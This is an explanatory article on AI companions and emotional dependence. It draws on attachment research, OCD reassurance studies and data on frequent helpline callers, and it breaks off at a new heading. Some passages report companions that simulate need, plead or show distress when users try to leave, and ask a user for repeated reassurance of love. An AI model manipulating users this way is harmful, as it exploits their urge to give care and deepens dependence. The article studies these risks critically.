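# AI companions that never tire: dependence, and whether machines should have human limits

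## What limits do human helpers have that AI companions lack?

An AI companion is a conversational AI that someone uses for an ongoing personal relationship, whether or not it was built for that. Replika and Character.AI are built for such relationships, while ChatGPT and Claude are general assistants that people also confide in. A therapy chatbot is a conversational AI designed to treat or relieve a mental health problem. All of these systems have tireless availability, meaning they respond at any hour, for any length of time, without losing patience. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* surveyed a student sample and a general sample, and most participants in both ranked constant availability and accessibility as their top reasons for using chatbots for mental health support. Some clinicians and computer scientists suspect that this availability makes some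 people dependent, and that the ordinary limits of friends and therapists guard against dependence.

In a hypothetical case, a payroll clerk has convinced herself that she will lose her job over a mistake in last month's figures. At 2 a.m., for the ninth night in a row, she writes to someone about it.

If she writes to a friend at night, he is probably asleep. He may have answered on the first two nights, when the worry was new. By the ninth, he replies at breakfast and tells her, a little curtly, that she has asked him this all week and should either tell her manager or come for a walk on Saturday. On the walk, he will want to talk about his father, who is ill.

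A therapist reads the message during working hours. At the next appointment she focuses more on the nine nights than on the payroll figures. She recognises reassurance seeking, which means repeatedly asking for comfort about the same fear and getting only brief relief. She may decline to answer a tenth time and suggest that the clerk wait an hour before asking anyone and note what happens to the fear.

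The AI companion replies within seconds. Its ninth answer can be as long and as kind as its first, and if the clerk finds it unconvincing, she can rephrase the question and get another. The companion may advise her to speak to her manager, or mention the earlier nights if the product keeps a memory of them. Whether it does either depends on how the developer trained and configured it, since it has no fatigue or next appointment to prompt it.

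### The limits one by one

Relational limits are the bounds on what one person can give another. Seven of them bear on the clerk's case.

| Limit on a human helper | What an AI companion has instead | Where the difference shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Hours: people sleep, work and go away | Replies at any hour | Outages and lapsed subscriptions |
| Stamina: attention runs out | Conversations of almost any length | Free versions often offer less than paid ones |
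| Patience: repetition grates | The same warmth on the ninth night | An update can change the tone overnight |
| Memory: people forget, and let things drop | Potentially exact records of every exchange | Many products lose or omit earlier conversations |
| Other people to care for | Many users at once, none of whom has to wait | The user has no special claim on it |
| Needs of their own | None that the user has to meet | Some companions profess needs anyway |
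| An eventual end | No built-in end | The company can withdraw or replace the product |

The right-hand column matters because a user may come to rely on the companion being available, though nobody has promised that it will be. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, describes how model changes, service interruptions, subscriptions and memory constraints can turn an emotional attachment into a technical and economic dependence. A friend is unavailable for a few hours every night, and the clerk can plan for that. An AI companion is available almost every night, but it can disappear or change without warning, leaving the clerk with no substitute.

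An AI companion can cause problems whether it remembers or forgets. One that remembers the clerk's history spares her from explaining it again, but Frances and Noorily argue in *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) that the feeling of being known deepens emotional dependence. This is clinical opinion, and they offer no measurements to support it. A companion that forgets responds on the ninth night as if it were the first, so it cannot detect the pattern that the friend noticed by Wednesday.

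AI companions can simulate needs, displaying tiredness, loneliness, hurt or some other need as if it were their own. In the interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), participants described companions that told them they were needed, and one woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. Companions in the study also promised to be there whenever the user wanted. The friend's sick father takes the clerk's mind off her own worry for an hour. The friend's need for sleep then ends their conversation, whereas a companion's professed loneliness prolongs it.

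### What human limits might do for the person being helped

Nobody devised tiredness as a treatment, so the idea that it helps needs an argument. Four are available, and all four are hypotheses.

A human helper's limits may lead people to turn to others. If her friend is asleep, the clerk might ring her sister or, eventually, tell her manager. In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) compare loneliness to hunger or pain, a signal that moves people to contact a neglected friend or accept an invitation they would normally decline. A companion that soothes loneliness may also weaken that signal. This argument assumes that the person has somebody to go to. Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht accept this, and write that it would be cruel to deny companions to an isolated 85-year-old widow or someone housebound by disability.

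A second possible benefit is practice in coping alone. This benefit has the most developed theory, which comes from exposure and response prevention, the best-supported psychological treatment for obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD). A patient who fears contamination touches a door handle and then does not wash. He predicts illness, stays in doubt for hours, and does not fall ill. According to the inhibitory-learning account, this works because the patient forms a new memory of safety that competes with the old fear but does not erase it. Reassurance ends the doubt early, so the patient does not get to test his prediction.

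In *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) call the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that this learning requires "therapeutic friction". The amount of friction depends on how quickly a helper answers, how fully the answer settles the doubt, how closely it fits the particular fear, how hard it is to get, and how often the helper will give it before refusing. A chatbot will regenerate its answer until one fits, whereas a relative answers only once or twice.

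The paper qualifies this argument. No study has yet tested whether reassurance from an AI weakens the learning, and the case is strongest for OCD, which the clerk may not have. A helper who never answers is no better. A person who answered instantly, with certainty and without limit would do the same damage, so the argument is about how a helper responds, whether the helper is a person or a machine.

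The clerk can also learn from a friend's curt reply that nine nights is a lot. OCD symptoms often worsen when relatives keep answering ritual questions, but relatives can also refuse, negotiate or join the treatment. Zaboski and colleagues point out that a chatbot does not reliably recognise that its reassurance may be part of the disorder. Irritation is still a crude gauge, because one friend loses patience on the second night of a real emergency and another never does. A person who feels like a burden may also hide the worry, and people with OCD already often seek reassurance covertly.

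The last hypothesis is about give and take. Friends make each other compromise, listen when they would rather talk, and hear that they are wrong. Zohar and colleagues argue that this effort deepens a relationship, and that losing it would matter most to adolescents who are still learning to form one. They describe the value of friction as an inverted U, where too little and too much are both harmful. The research behind that curve is about effort and the sense of meaning people get from tasks, so applying it to friendship is an analogy.

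### A map of harmful traits

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to collect such worries. It analyses four traits in detail and another fourteen briefly. It links each of the four to possible causes, such as commercial incentives or the digital nature of the product, and to harms such as reduced autonomy or poorer human relationships. Three of the eighteen traits correspond closely to missing human limits.

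The first limit that AI companions lack is a natural endpoint. People move away, quarrel, retire and die, but a companion can persist indefinitely, and a company that earns money from subscriptions has little reason to build in an ending. The user must therefore end the relationship alone. The paper quotes a Replika user who had stopped talking to his companion for about a day after realising that its existence depended on his attention and that he had no plan for what would become of it without him. His difficulty was guilt, with no sign of craving, which suggests that people can stay in an endless relationship out of guilt as well as for comfort.

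The paper discusses persistent exact memory in only a few lines. It grants that users would enjoy a companion that never forgets their preferences or stories, but suggests that perfect recall on one side could unbalance the relationship.

An unconditionally amiable companion always likes the user and never feels, or appears to feel, anger, contempt or disgust. This differs from sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, because such a companion could correct a user's facts or refuse a request and still be warm. The fear is that users will get fewer of the negative reactions that correct behaviour, come to see one-sided relationships as normal, and lose tolerance for difficult people.

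The paper presents each proposed causal link as a hypothesis for later testing, by randomised trials among other methods. It draws candidate traits from real incidents, expert discussion and science fiction, and includes those judged plausibly harmful. It concedes that the end of a human relationship can cause profound suffering, so it is unclear whether a relationship without an end is worse. Its case against endless relationships rests on a comparison with a better-designed companion. It also lists among the benefits that a companion that never tires, never judges and always responds may help people with depression or anxiety through hard periods.

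### What counts as emotional dependence

Emotional dependence means relying on one source of comfort in a way that is hard to control, is distressing to interrupt, and crowds out other support. All three must be present, because any one alone can be part of a fairly ordinary life.

A person can use an AI heavily without depending on it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, and instructed it to judge dependency by what happens when the AI is unavailable. If the user functions normally, the rating is "none", however long or frequent the conversations. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) also suggests that heavy use and dependence differ, because young adults' reports of their own behaviour did not match measures of dependence based on time spent.

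Attachment is a bond with someone whom a person seeks out for comfort and misses when they are apart, and most attachments do no harm. Sharma and colleagues measure attachment on a separate scale from dependence, so calling the AI a friend does not by itself make a user count as dependent. Questionnaires often fail to separate the two. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) includes "I regard this AI as my emotional companion" among its "emotional dependence" items, although someone could agree with that statement while sleeping well and seeing friends every week.

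Ordinary reliance means turning to a source for comfort while still being able to turn elsewhere. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) use "overreliance" only for reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy, and they record harm separately. They studied 114 conversations donated by adult users of Replika and Character.AI, and found at least one behaviour related to overreliance in 63.2% and observable harm in 10.5%.

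The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because sharing details of private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion made up about 62% of all the instances. In five instances users said they had no need to talk to others, and in one they returned compulsively. These two behaviours come closest to dependence in the strict sense. They may be rare, or transcripts may not capture them well, since neglected friendships and failed attempts to stop occur outside the conversation. The annotators also agreed least about compulsive return.

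Clinical definitions can be stricter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes emotional dependence in terms of intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings. In research on dependent personality disorder, *The Relationship Between Early Maladaptive Schemas and Cluster C Personality Disorder Traits* distinguishes emotional dependency, which centres on fear of abandonment and the belief that one cannot function without a nurturing relationship, from functional dependency, which centres on trouble making decisions and a constant search for guidance.

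The clerk's nine nights with the app don't by themselves show whether she is dependent on it. If the app fails on the tenth night and she sleeps badly, then calls her sister in the morning, she has been relying on it. She is dependent if she panics, has already tried to quit, and stopped telling her friend anything weeks ago.

### The hazard claim

People also become dependent on humans who have every limit in the table. *Childhood cumulative risk and relationship addiction* reviews an extreme form, in which a person's self-worth depends entirely on a romantic partner and even short separations cause panic. Limits evidently do not prevent dependence, so a claim about tireless availability has to be comparative. One such claim is that, over some months, a tireless AI companion makes more of its users emotionally dependent than the same companion would with limits on its hours, conversation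 length or patience.

Testing the claim about "the same companion" requires changing only the companion's limits. Researchers would randomly assign people to a limited or an unlimited version of one system, then interrupt access for both groups and record distress, failed attempts to cut down, and contact with other sources of support. If the unlimited group fares no worse, in a trial large enough to detect a difference that matters, the claim is false for that kind of user over that length of time. A survey showing that heavy users are more dependent would not support the claim, because people who are already lonely or anxious may use companions more. Comparing a companion that pleads with users to stay with a plainer one that closes at midnight would not support it either, because the pleading might explain the whole difference.

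A narrower version of the claim covers only people prone to reassurance seeking, and it could be true even if the general claim is false. Zaboski and colleagues propose tests that suit it. One varies the speed, certainty, fit and repeatability of reassurance while keeping its source the same. If their account is right, those properties should impair learning regardless of whether a person or a machine supplies the answer. Another tests whether the outcome of treatment is better predicted by what patients use an AI for or by how often they use it. If frequency is the better predictor, their case for looking at purpose weakens.

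Neither version implies that users are worse off on balance. The 85-year-old widow might become dependent on a companion and still be happier than she was with nobody to talk to. A trial that compared only limited and unlimited companions would miss this, so it would need a third group with no companion.

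## What does attachment research predict?

Attachment theory gives reasons to expect either result from a trial comparing limited and unlimited companions. Some attachment research suggests that people who can count on comfort become more independent. Other work on infants suggests that people develop by coping with small lapses in comfort, and a tireless companion might never have such lapses.

### What an attachment figure does

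The British psychiatrist John Bowlby proposed that infants have an inborn system that keeps them close to someone who can protect them, called an attachment figure. Fear, illness or tiredness activates the system, and contact with the attachment figure deactivates it. Later researchers extended the idea to adults, whose attachment figures are usually partners, parents or close friends.

Attachment has four signs. Proximity seeking is trying to stay near or in touch with the attachment figure. Separation distress is sadness or anxiety when the figure is absent or lost. The figure is a safe haven if the person turns to them for comfort when distressed, and a secure base if confidence in them lets the person explore and act alone. The payroll clerk uses her companion as a safe haven when she writes to it at 2 a.m. It would be a secure base if knowing she could come back to it gave her the courage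 to tell her manager.

Mary Ainsworth, a psychologist who had worked with Bowlby, devised a way to observe these signs in one-year-olds. In her Strange Situation, a mother twice leaves her child in an unfamiliar playroom for a few minutes and then returns. Secure children greet her, calm down and go back to the toys. Avoidant children turn away from her. Anxious children cling to her, struggle against her and are hard to soothe. After visiting families at home, Ainsworth concluded that mothers of secure infants had responded promptly and appropriately to their babies' signals, while mothers of anxious infants had been inconsistent.

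The usual explanation for the anxious pattern is hyperactivation. An infant whose mother comes only sometimes cannot tell which cry will bring her, so the infant does better to cry longer and to stay close even when nothing is wrong. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes hyperactivation in adults as anxiety about the relationship and intensified seeking of reassurance, closeness and care. People who expect rejection may instead play down their distress, which is called avoidance. Adult questionnaires score anxiety and avoidance separately, and people who score low on both count as secure.

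### Why reliable comfort might make people independent

If uncertainty drives anxious seeking, reliable comfort should reduce that seeking. Bell and Ainsworth reported something like this in 1972, after following 26 infants through their first year. Babies whose mothers had ignored more of their early crying tended to cry more later. This went against the common advice that answering every cry spoils a child.

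Feeney (2007), in *The dependency paradox in close relationships*, tested the same idea on adult couples. She hypothesized that people whose partners accept their dependence when they need support will become less dependent and more self-sufficient. In two studies, she collected reports from both members of each couple and watched them interact in a laboratory. She also gave individuals a task to do alone, varied the help that seemed to come from their partners, and observed how they responded. She then followed couples for six months to see whether earlier acceptance predicted how far people pursued goals on their own. The results from all these methods supported the hypothesis.

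The follow-up is stronger evidence than a single survey because it measures acceptance before the independent striving that acceptance is meant to explain. It cannot rule out that people who were already confident are easier to support. The laboratory experiment handles that problem better, but it covers only one short task.

Feeney's hypothesis is about responding sensitively to distress, which is different from responding without limit. A partner who answers the payroll question for the ninth time is available, but may have misread what the clerk needs. *Social support is a balancing act* (Jakubiak, Fuentes and colleagues, 2022), a later paper Feeney co-wrote, treats support for a partner's independence as a second ingredient alongside support for dependence. A companion could provide both by comforting the clerk and then encouraging her to speak to her manager, but its availability doesn't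 determine whether it will.

### Why people might need tolerable failures

Donald Winnicott, an English paediatrician and psychoanalyst, gave the best-known account of why perfect care could be a problem. His "good-enough" mother adapts almost completely to her newborn's needs at first, then less and less as the infant grows better able to cope with her failures. Winnicott thought that an infant whose every wish came true at once would have no reason to distinguish the world from its own wishes. An infant learns from small disappointments that other people exist separately and that frustration passes.

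Winnicott based this account on clinical work and did not measure it. It does not justify neglect or withdrawing care on a fixed schedule, because a caregiver's failures help only if they follow a period of dependable care and are no more than the infant can bear.

The American psychologist Edward Tronick and his colleagues measured ordinary failures of coordination by filming mothers and infants playing face to face and coding the expressions and attention of both, moment by moment. In a match, for example, both might be smiling at each other, while in a mismatch the mother might be trying to play as the baby looks away. Even pairs that were doing well matched only about 30% of the time. They repaired many mismatches within seconds, about a third of them at the next step of the exchange.

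Tronick argued that these repairs teach an infant that bad moments end and that the infant can help end them. Some support comes from his still-face procedure, in which a mother keeps her face expressionless for a couple of minutes. Infants who had experienced more repairs in ordinary play made more attempts to get her to respond.

A mismatch of this sort lasts seconds and happens while the mother is present and trying to respond, so Tronick's figures do not show that anyone benefits from a helper's sleeping for eight hours. An AI companion can also repair small mismatches, at any hour, by correcting itself when the clerk tells it that it has misunderstood her. The friend's curt reply at breakfast is closer to mismatch and repair than his sleeping is, because he is annoyed with her, she learns this, and they still go for the walk on Saturday.

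The case for reliable comfort and the case for tolerable failure both require care that is dependable at the start and fitted to the person's state, and both treat random absence as harmful. They differ on what happens when a helper stays fully available after the person could manage with less help. Feeney's work implies that people will use the helper less as their confidence grows, while Winnicott's account implies that some of them will not find out that they can manage.

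### From infants and couples to software

Even the research on infants is less settled than these accounts make it sound. Hubbard and van IJzendoorn repeated the crying study in 1991 with 50 Dutch infants and found that babies whose mothers ignored more of their early crying later cried less often. They suggested that good care may involve answering serious distress quickly but briefly leaving mild fussing alone. The link between sensitive care and secure attachment has held up, but it is modest. De Wolff and van IJzendoorn's 1997 meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.24, which means that measured sensitivity accounted for about 6% of the variation in security.

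These findings are also hard to apply to the clerk. An infant is still learning to calm itself, whereas the clerk has been able to do so for decades, even if she can't at night. Winnicott's argument that failure must keep pace with development has no obvious meaning for someone who has finished developing. It might apply better to a 14-year-old with a companion, or to an adult learning to tolerate doubt in treatment for OCD.

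Couples are a closer comparison, since they are adults choosing whom to lean on. But even the most accepting partner in Feeney's studies slept, went to work and had needs of their own, and so was far more limited than a chatbot. Her results compare more responsive people with less responsive ones, so extending them to a helper with no limits is a guess about a range the studies didn't cover.

If a partner gets out of bed to comfort the clerk, she also learns that she matters enough to be worth the trouble. A companion's reply doesn't give her that evidence. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (2026) cites the argument that AI systems may reproduce some functions of close relationships without reciprocity, mutual obligation or sacrifice. If confidence grows from evidence of another person's commitment, a reply that takes no effort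 may comfort the clerk without making her more secure. If it grows simply from expecting an answer, the companion should be good at building it. Feeney's studies cannot separate these two explanations, because responding always takes a person some time and effort.

### Companions as "hyper attachment" objects

De Freitas, a researcher at Harvard Business School, argues that AI companions are unusually strong attachment figures. He compares them with objects, celebrities, pets and people on seven features that he expects to intensify attachment or the urge to give care: reciprocity, empathy, availability, apparent sentience, validation, freedom from judgement, and the ability to elicit care. He says companions have all seven, at least in part.

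People have five of the seven features, lacking reliable availability and freedom from judgement. Pets also have five, lacking empathy and validation. Celebrities have only an inner life, since they don't respond to a fan or know that the fan exists. De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment" objects because they combine what these targets offer separately. He presents the comparison as a set of ideal types, so it is a hypothesis about which features matter and does not measure their strength.

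The evidence he reviews suggests that users form strong attachments to AI companions, though not their strongest. Replika users rated themselves closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. In another study he reviews, texting daily with a randomly chosen human peer relieved loneliness more than texting daily with a companion. He notes that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

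Availability alone cannot explain the bond. ChatGPT is about as available as Replika, yet users in a similar study ranked it below all their human relationships. The two groups chose different products for different reasons, so the comparison cannot show what caused the difference. But it suggests that the companion's persona and warmth and the user's purposes matter a great deal, and that limiting the hours a companion is available would leave much of the attachment in place.

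De Freitas sees the danger in unreliable or manipulative care. Abrupt updates and erratic responses to a crisis could make a companion resemble an inconsistent caregiver and so produce hyperactivation. A companion that simulates need, for example by showing distress when the user tries to leave, could keep people engaged by appealing to their urge to give care. He concludes that designers should remove these features but keep consistent availability, validation and empathic responses.

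This conclusion follows if the reliability account is correct for adults using software. De Freitas does not test it against a companion with limits, and none of the studies he cites varies availability while holding everything else constant. Neacșu (2026), in *AI in Psychotherapy*, starts from the same theory but is more worried. She argues that constant availability, personalisation and apparent responsiveness reproduce the conditions in which attachments normally form, and that someone whose only support is always available can easily become dependent on it. Her article is a narrative review and does not settle the matter either. Both agree that availability helps a bond to form, but it remains unclear whether the bond then gives people the confidence to act alone.

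### Comfort has better evidence than confidence

Some of the evidence that companions serve as a safe haven comes from experiments. De Freitas describes studies in which talking to a companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The main reason appeared to be that people felt heard. Over a week of daily use, the relief recurred after each session but did not build up. This is good evidence that companions comfort people for a while. It fits both accounts, because a person can get comfort every night without becoming more able to do without it.

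The evidence for a secure base is weaker, and De Freitas calls it the most tentative of the four. His main example is a six-week study in which students assigned a wellness companion felt more connected to their university than students assigned nothing, but a weekly phone call or a walking group might have done as much. He also cites a survey in which 18% of teenagers used companions to practise social interactions, though this doesn't show whether they later found it easier to talk to people. A four-week trial and a 12-month panel study that he cites raise the concern that companions replace human contact, but he points out that neither had a comparison group without AI.

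Liu, Lo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 612 people in mainland China for *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions*. People who were more attached to their companions reported higher wellbeing, less loneliness and a clearer sense of who they were, which in turn were associated with more social activity offline. A secure base would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency for cheerful, sociable people to form warmer bonds with everything, including their apps. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

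The results were less encouraging in Shen, Liu and Yan's (2026) *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, a survey of 395 adult chatbot users in China. People who relied more on chatbots for information, emotional support and everyday decisions reported lower resilience, meaning the ability to recover from setbacks. This survey also can't establish cause, since people who cope badly have more reason to seek help. The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues measured attachment, while Shen and colleagues measured reliance. A user could feel strongly attached to a chatbot and still cope well without consulting it about every decision.

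A direct test would measure exploration. Researchers could ask people to hold a difficult conversation or solve a problem alone, and tell half of them that their companion would be there afterwards. If the companion is a secure base, those people should persist longer and ask for less help. Feeney's studies of couples are much closer to this design than any of the companion research described here.

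### Anxious and avoidant users

Hyperactivation should make a tireless companion especially attractive to anxiously attached people, because a companion that always replies removes the uncertainty that troubles them in human relationships. Several surveys support part of this prediction. Heng and Zhang (2025), summarised in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, linked attachment anxiety to problematic use, which they measured with items such as trying and failing to cut back. Cheng (2026) reports that, in a sample of 375, attachment anxiety predicted stronger attachment to AI (standardised coefficient 0.44) and avoidance predicted weaker attachment (−0.53).

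The pattern is much weaker in ordinary chatbot use. Greenwood and Shang (2026), in *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, surveyed 361 American chatbot users, half aged 18 to 24 and half aged 48 to 54. Attachment anxiety had no significant link with how often people used chatbots or how comforting they found them. It correlated only with finding chatbots easier to deal with than people, and that correlation, 0.15, accounts for about 2% of the variation. People with more attachment anxiety may see the appeal of a chatbot without using one more often or getting more comfort from it.

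Anxiously attached people may also distrust AI. *Trust, Anxious Attachment, and Conversational AI Adoption Intentions in Digital Counseling* (2025) describes research by Gillath and colleagues in which people higher in attachment anxiety trusted AI less. Trust fell when the researchers heightened participants' anxiety and rose when they made participants feel more secure. The research was about AI in general and took place before companion chatbots were common, but it counts against the idea that anxious people will attach to anything that answers them. They may test an AI companion's reliability the way they test a partner's.

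Avoidant users' behavior is harder to predict. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, interviewed seven students who used ChatGPT and were in romantic relationships. The three who described themselves as secure used it to sort out their thoughts and still talked to their partners. The avoidant students used it so that they didn't have to be vulnerable with a partner, and one admitted that it might be "a crutch". None of the seven was anxiously attached. The study is compatible with Cheng's survey, since an avoidant person may turn to a chatbot because it requires no closeness, and so score low on attachment to it.

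An avoidant user could therefore lose human support without looking emotionally dependent. When the chatbot was unavailable, such a user might not miss it and would confide in nobody. Asking users whether they love the AI or would panic at losing it would not identify this person, but asking whom they last confided in might.

### Whether these bonds are attachments

Researchers disagree about whether bonds with chatbots are attachments and whether heavy use is an addiction. According to *Human-AI attachment* (2026), some scholars argue that work on AI has departed from the classic definition of attachment, which concerns bonds between people. If they are right, both predictions may rest on a theory meant for human relationships. The objection is a serious one because much of the evidence comes from questionnaires that assume what they are supposed to measure.

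*People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025) counts at least four scales of "ChatGPT addiction", all adapted from criteria for substance use disorders. It argues that calling heavy use an addiction requires convincing evidence of harm and impaired control, among other things. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026), some dependence scales risk mixing up emotional and practical reliance. A student who cannot write an essay without ChatGPT and a widower who talks to a companion every evening could get similar scores.

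*Human-AI attachment* also describes researchers who accept that a person has a robust attachment to an AI if the person seeks it out when upset, shows marked distress when separated from it, and consistently finds safety or comfort in it. These criteria omit exploration, so a bond could qualify even if the AI never served as a secure base from which the person explores. The lack of reciprocity is a weaker objection to calling the bond attachment, since an infant is attached to its mother without looking after her.

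Researchers can test the hazard claim without deciding whether the bond is an attachment, by looking for loss of control, distress at interruption and the crowding out of other support. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026) draws a similar distinction, proposing that a strong bond becomes a concern when a person repeatedly cannot adapt to changes in it and daily life suffers. The objection does undermine any confident forecast from the theory, including the one behind De Freitas's advice to keep constant availability.

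### Observations that would separate the predictions

Both accounts predict that users will like an available companion, feel better after talking to it and miss it when it goes. Most existing data are of this kind, so they cannot be used to tell which account is right. A more useful study would compare, over months, users who have constant access to a companion with users who have the same companion with limits.

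| What researchers would observe | If reliable comfort builds independence | If people need tolerable failures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated contact about the same worry | Falls as users become sure of an answer | Stays level or rises |
| A planned week without the companion | Users with constant access cope at least as well as the others | Users with constant access cope worse |
| Difficult steps taken alone, such as telling a manager | More common with constant access | More common with limits |
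| Attachment anxiety at the end of the trial | Lower with constant access | Lower with limits |

Distress during the week without access would need careful interpretation, because some sadness is normal when any attachment figure is away. Better measures are whether people still sleep and work, and whether they find comfort elsewhere. *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* (2026), an experiment limited to three conversational turns, makes a similar recommendation that longer studies track reassurance seeking, whether users actually return, reactions to temporary unavailability, use of human support, and attempts to cope without AI.

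The kind of limit also matters. Random outages would make a poor test, since on both accounts they should do harm. A fixed closing time is fairer because users can plan for it, but it applies whether or not they are ready to be alone. Testing Winnicott's account requires a third version of the companion, one that answers fully at first and then leaves slightly longer gaps as the user copes with the earlier ones. If people given that version became no more independent than people with constant access, the argument for tolerable failure would have failed a test of its own prediction.

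## What happened when human helpers were available without limit?

No one person can be available without limit, but a rota of people can come close. Crisis helplines date from the 1950s, and many now answer at any hour. Some therapists also give patients a number to ring in the evening or at weekends. Helplines and therapists have dealt for decades with people who keep coming back, so they offer the nearest test, without AI, of the claim that unlimited availability is hazardous.

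### Frequent callers to an Australian helpline

Lifeline, Australia's largest telephone helpline, takes calls day and night. In *Frequent callers to telephone helplines*, Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues (2016) analysed 411,725 calls that 98,174 people made to Lifeline over 18 months. They counted someone as a frequent caller if, over any period longer than a week, the person averaged at least two calls every three days, or about 20 a month. The 2,594 people who met that definition, about 3% of callers, made 247,547 of the calls, or 60%. They averaged about 95 calls each, compared with 1.7 for everyone else.

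The exact figures depend on how a service identifies its callers. Pirkis and colleagues assumed that each encrypted phone number belonged to one person, so people sharing a phone would be counted as one very frequent caller. Mishara and Côté (2024), in *How to Help Frequent Callers to Suicide Prevention Helplines*, found that American records had overcounted frequent callers because some internet phone services route all their calls through a single number. Calls were also less concentrated among frequent callers in the United States, where the 0.2% of callers who rang the national line 30 times or more in October 2020 made 7% of its calls.

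A skew like this, which is also found in chatbot use, doesn't explain why people call. For *Frequent Users of Crisis Helplines*, Middleton (2017) interviewed 19 people who said they had called Lifeline at least 20 times in the past month, and found three patterns. Six people described dependent calling, a daily habit with no particular trigger. Nine called for emotional support they could not get elsewhere. Nine called when something had upset them, and five of these also called for support at other times.

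Unrestricted access mattered to these callers, and over half mentioned it. Lifeline usually ended a call after about 30 minutes, but the callers did not much mind because they could ring back. One man said half an hour gave him a little space, and he might then wait two or three hours before phoning again. A younger man began ringing about once a month, when he first had suicidal thoughts. Five years later he was ringing three to five times a day and felt he could not get better without it.

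Callers also hung up on unhelpful counsellors and rang again, knowing that a national line would probably connect them to somebody else. Chatbot users can do something similar, but faster, by regenerating an answer.

Pirkis and colleagues conclude that anonymity and unlimited calls reinforce frequent calling. They rely on what callers said about themselves, because they had no similar helpline with rationed calls for comparison. The rest of their research suggests that illness and isolation could explain much of the calling. Among 69 frequent callers who answered a survey, 68% had been feeling very nervous, anxious or depressed, 59% had nobody else to talk to, and 39% said they were in an immediate crisis. The last figure may be too low, because staff did not invite callers they judged to be in immediate crisis. Of the 19 people interviewed, 15 were unable to work. In the call records, suicidality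 and self-harm were more common among frequent callers.

Some of these callers come close to emotional dependence as defined earlier, because they found the urge to ring hard to control. The evidence that the helpline replaced other support is weak. In a separate group of patients with symptoms of depression, the 16 who used helplines at least weekly were more likely than others to see psychologists and psychiatrists and to visit emergency departments. Nobody recorded how the frequent callers coped when they could not get through, which would have been the most direct test of dependence.

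### Did set calling times help?

Pirkis and colleagues proposed that each frequent caller should have a dedicated, specially trained supporter and set times to call. The caller would give up anonymity and agree with the supporter on the frequency and length of calls. Calls might start daily, then taper to weekly, fortnightly and monthly. The supporter would follow up on earlier conversations, set homework and steer the caller away from repeating the same discussions. In an acute crisis, the caller could still use the ordinary line. Pirkis and colleagues wanted a randomised trial first, partly because callers might use both services.

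That trial does not seem to have happened. LifeLine International's *Frequent Caller Management* (2026), a guide for helplines in many countries, still describes the model as "proposed". Mishara, Côté and Dargis, in their *Systematic Review of Research and Interventions With Frequent Callers*, found too little evidence to say whether limiting calls or assigning one helper benefits callers. A few older studies reported fewer or shorter calls after such changes. Mishara and colleagues object that fewer calls reduce the helpline's workload, but researchers have rarely checked whether callers' symptoms or suicide risk also improved. They also describe an Australian programme of 12 calls from trained helpers. Participants were satisfied, but the programme had no comparison group and only 45% completed it.

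Lifeline itself ran the closest thing to a test. Lifeline Australia's *Frequent Help Seeker Project Alpha Closure Report & Recommendations* (2025) covers eight months in which nine paid crisis supporters took calls only from frequent callers. In one part of the project, a supporter rang each participant at arranged times twice a week for four weeks. Participants' own calls to Lifeline fell from an average of 65 in 30 days before the trial to 30 afterwards, and their total time on the phone fell from 22 hours to 11.

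The fall is large, but much of it could have happened anyway. People tend to join a programme when they are calling most, and Mishara and Côté found that 45% of one month's frequent callers in the United States dropped below 30 calls the next month. Helplines had limited the calls of only some of them. Lifeline reported no control group, and only 16 people completed the scheduled calls. Lifeline Australia's summary of their feedback, *Lifeline Calls You*, reports that most of them valued having the same supporter and knowing when the call would come, and that one had gone from ringing daily to about once a week. Two felt they had to stay in the trial even though it was not what they wanted. Lifeline now offers the calls as a small programme (web page, *Lifeline calls you*).

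In the same project, frequent callers were five times less likely to ring back within ten minutes after speaking to one of the nine specialist supporters than after speaking to other staff, although the line was equally open to them in both cases. The specialists had learned to acknowledge earlier calls and to avoid making people retell their stories. Lifeline did not randomly assign callers to supporters, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some repeat calls came from people who had not got what they needed the first time.

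The project changed how Lifeline sees frequent callers. Its chief executive wrote that staff had once discussed whether these callers were a problem to be solved, but now regard answering them as suicide prevention, however often they ring. Pirkis and colleagues wanted callers to move on from the service. Mishara and Côté are closer to Lifeline's new view. They think many frequent callers need long-term support and are often rejected when a helpline refers them elsewhere. But when they followed 24 American frequent callers for a month, 63% showed no noticeable change and three improved markedly. Continued access may have kept some of the others from getting worse, but the study had no comparison group to test this.

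### Ringing a therapist out of hours

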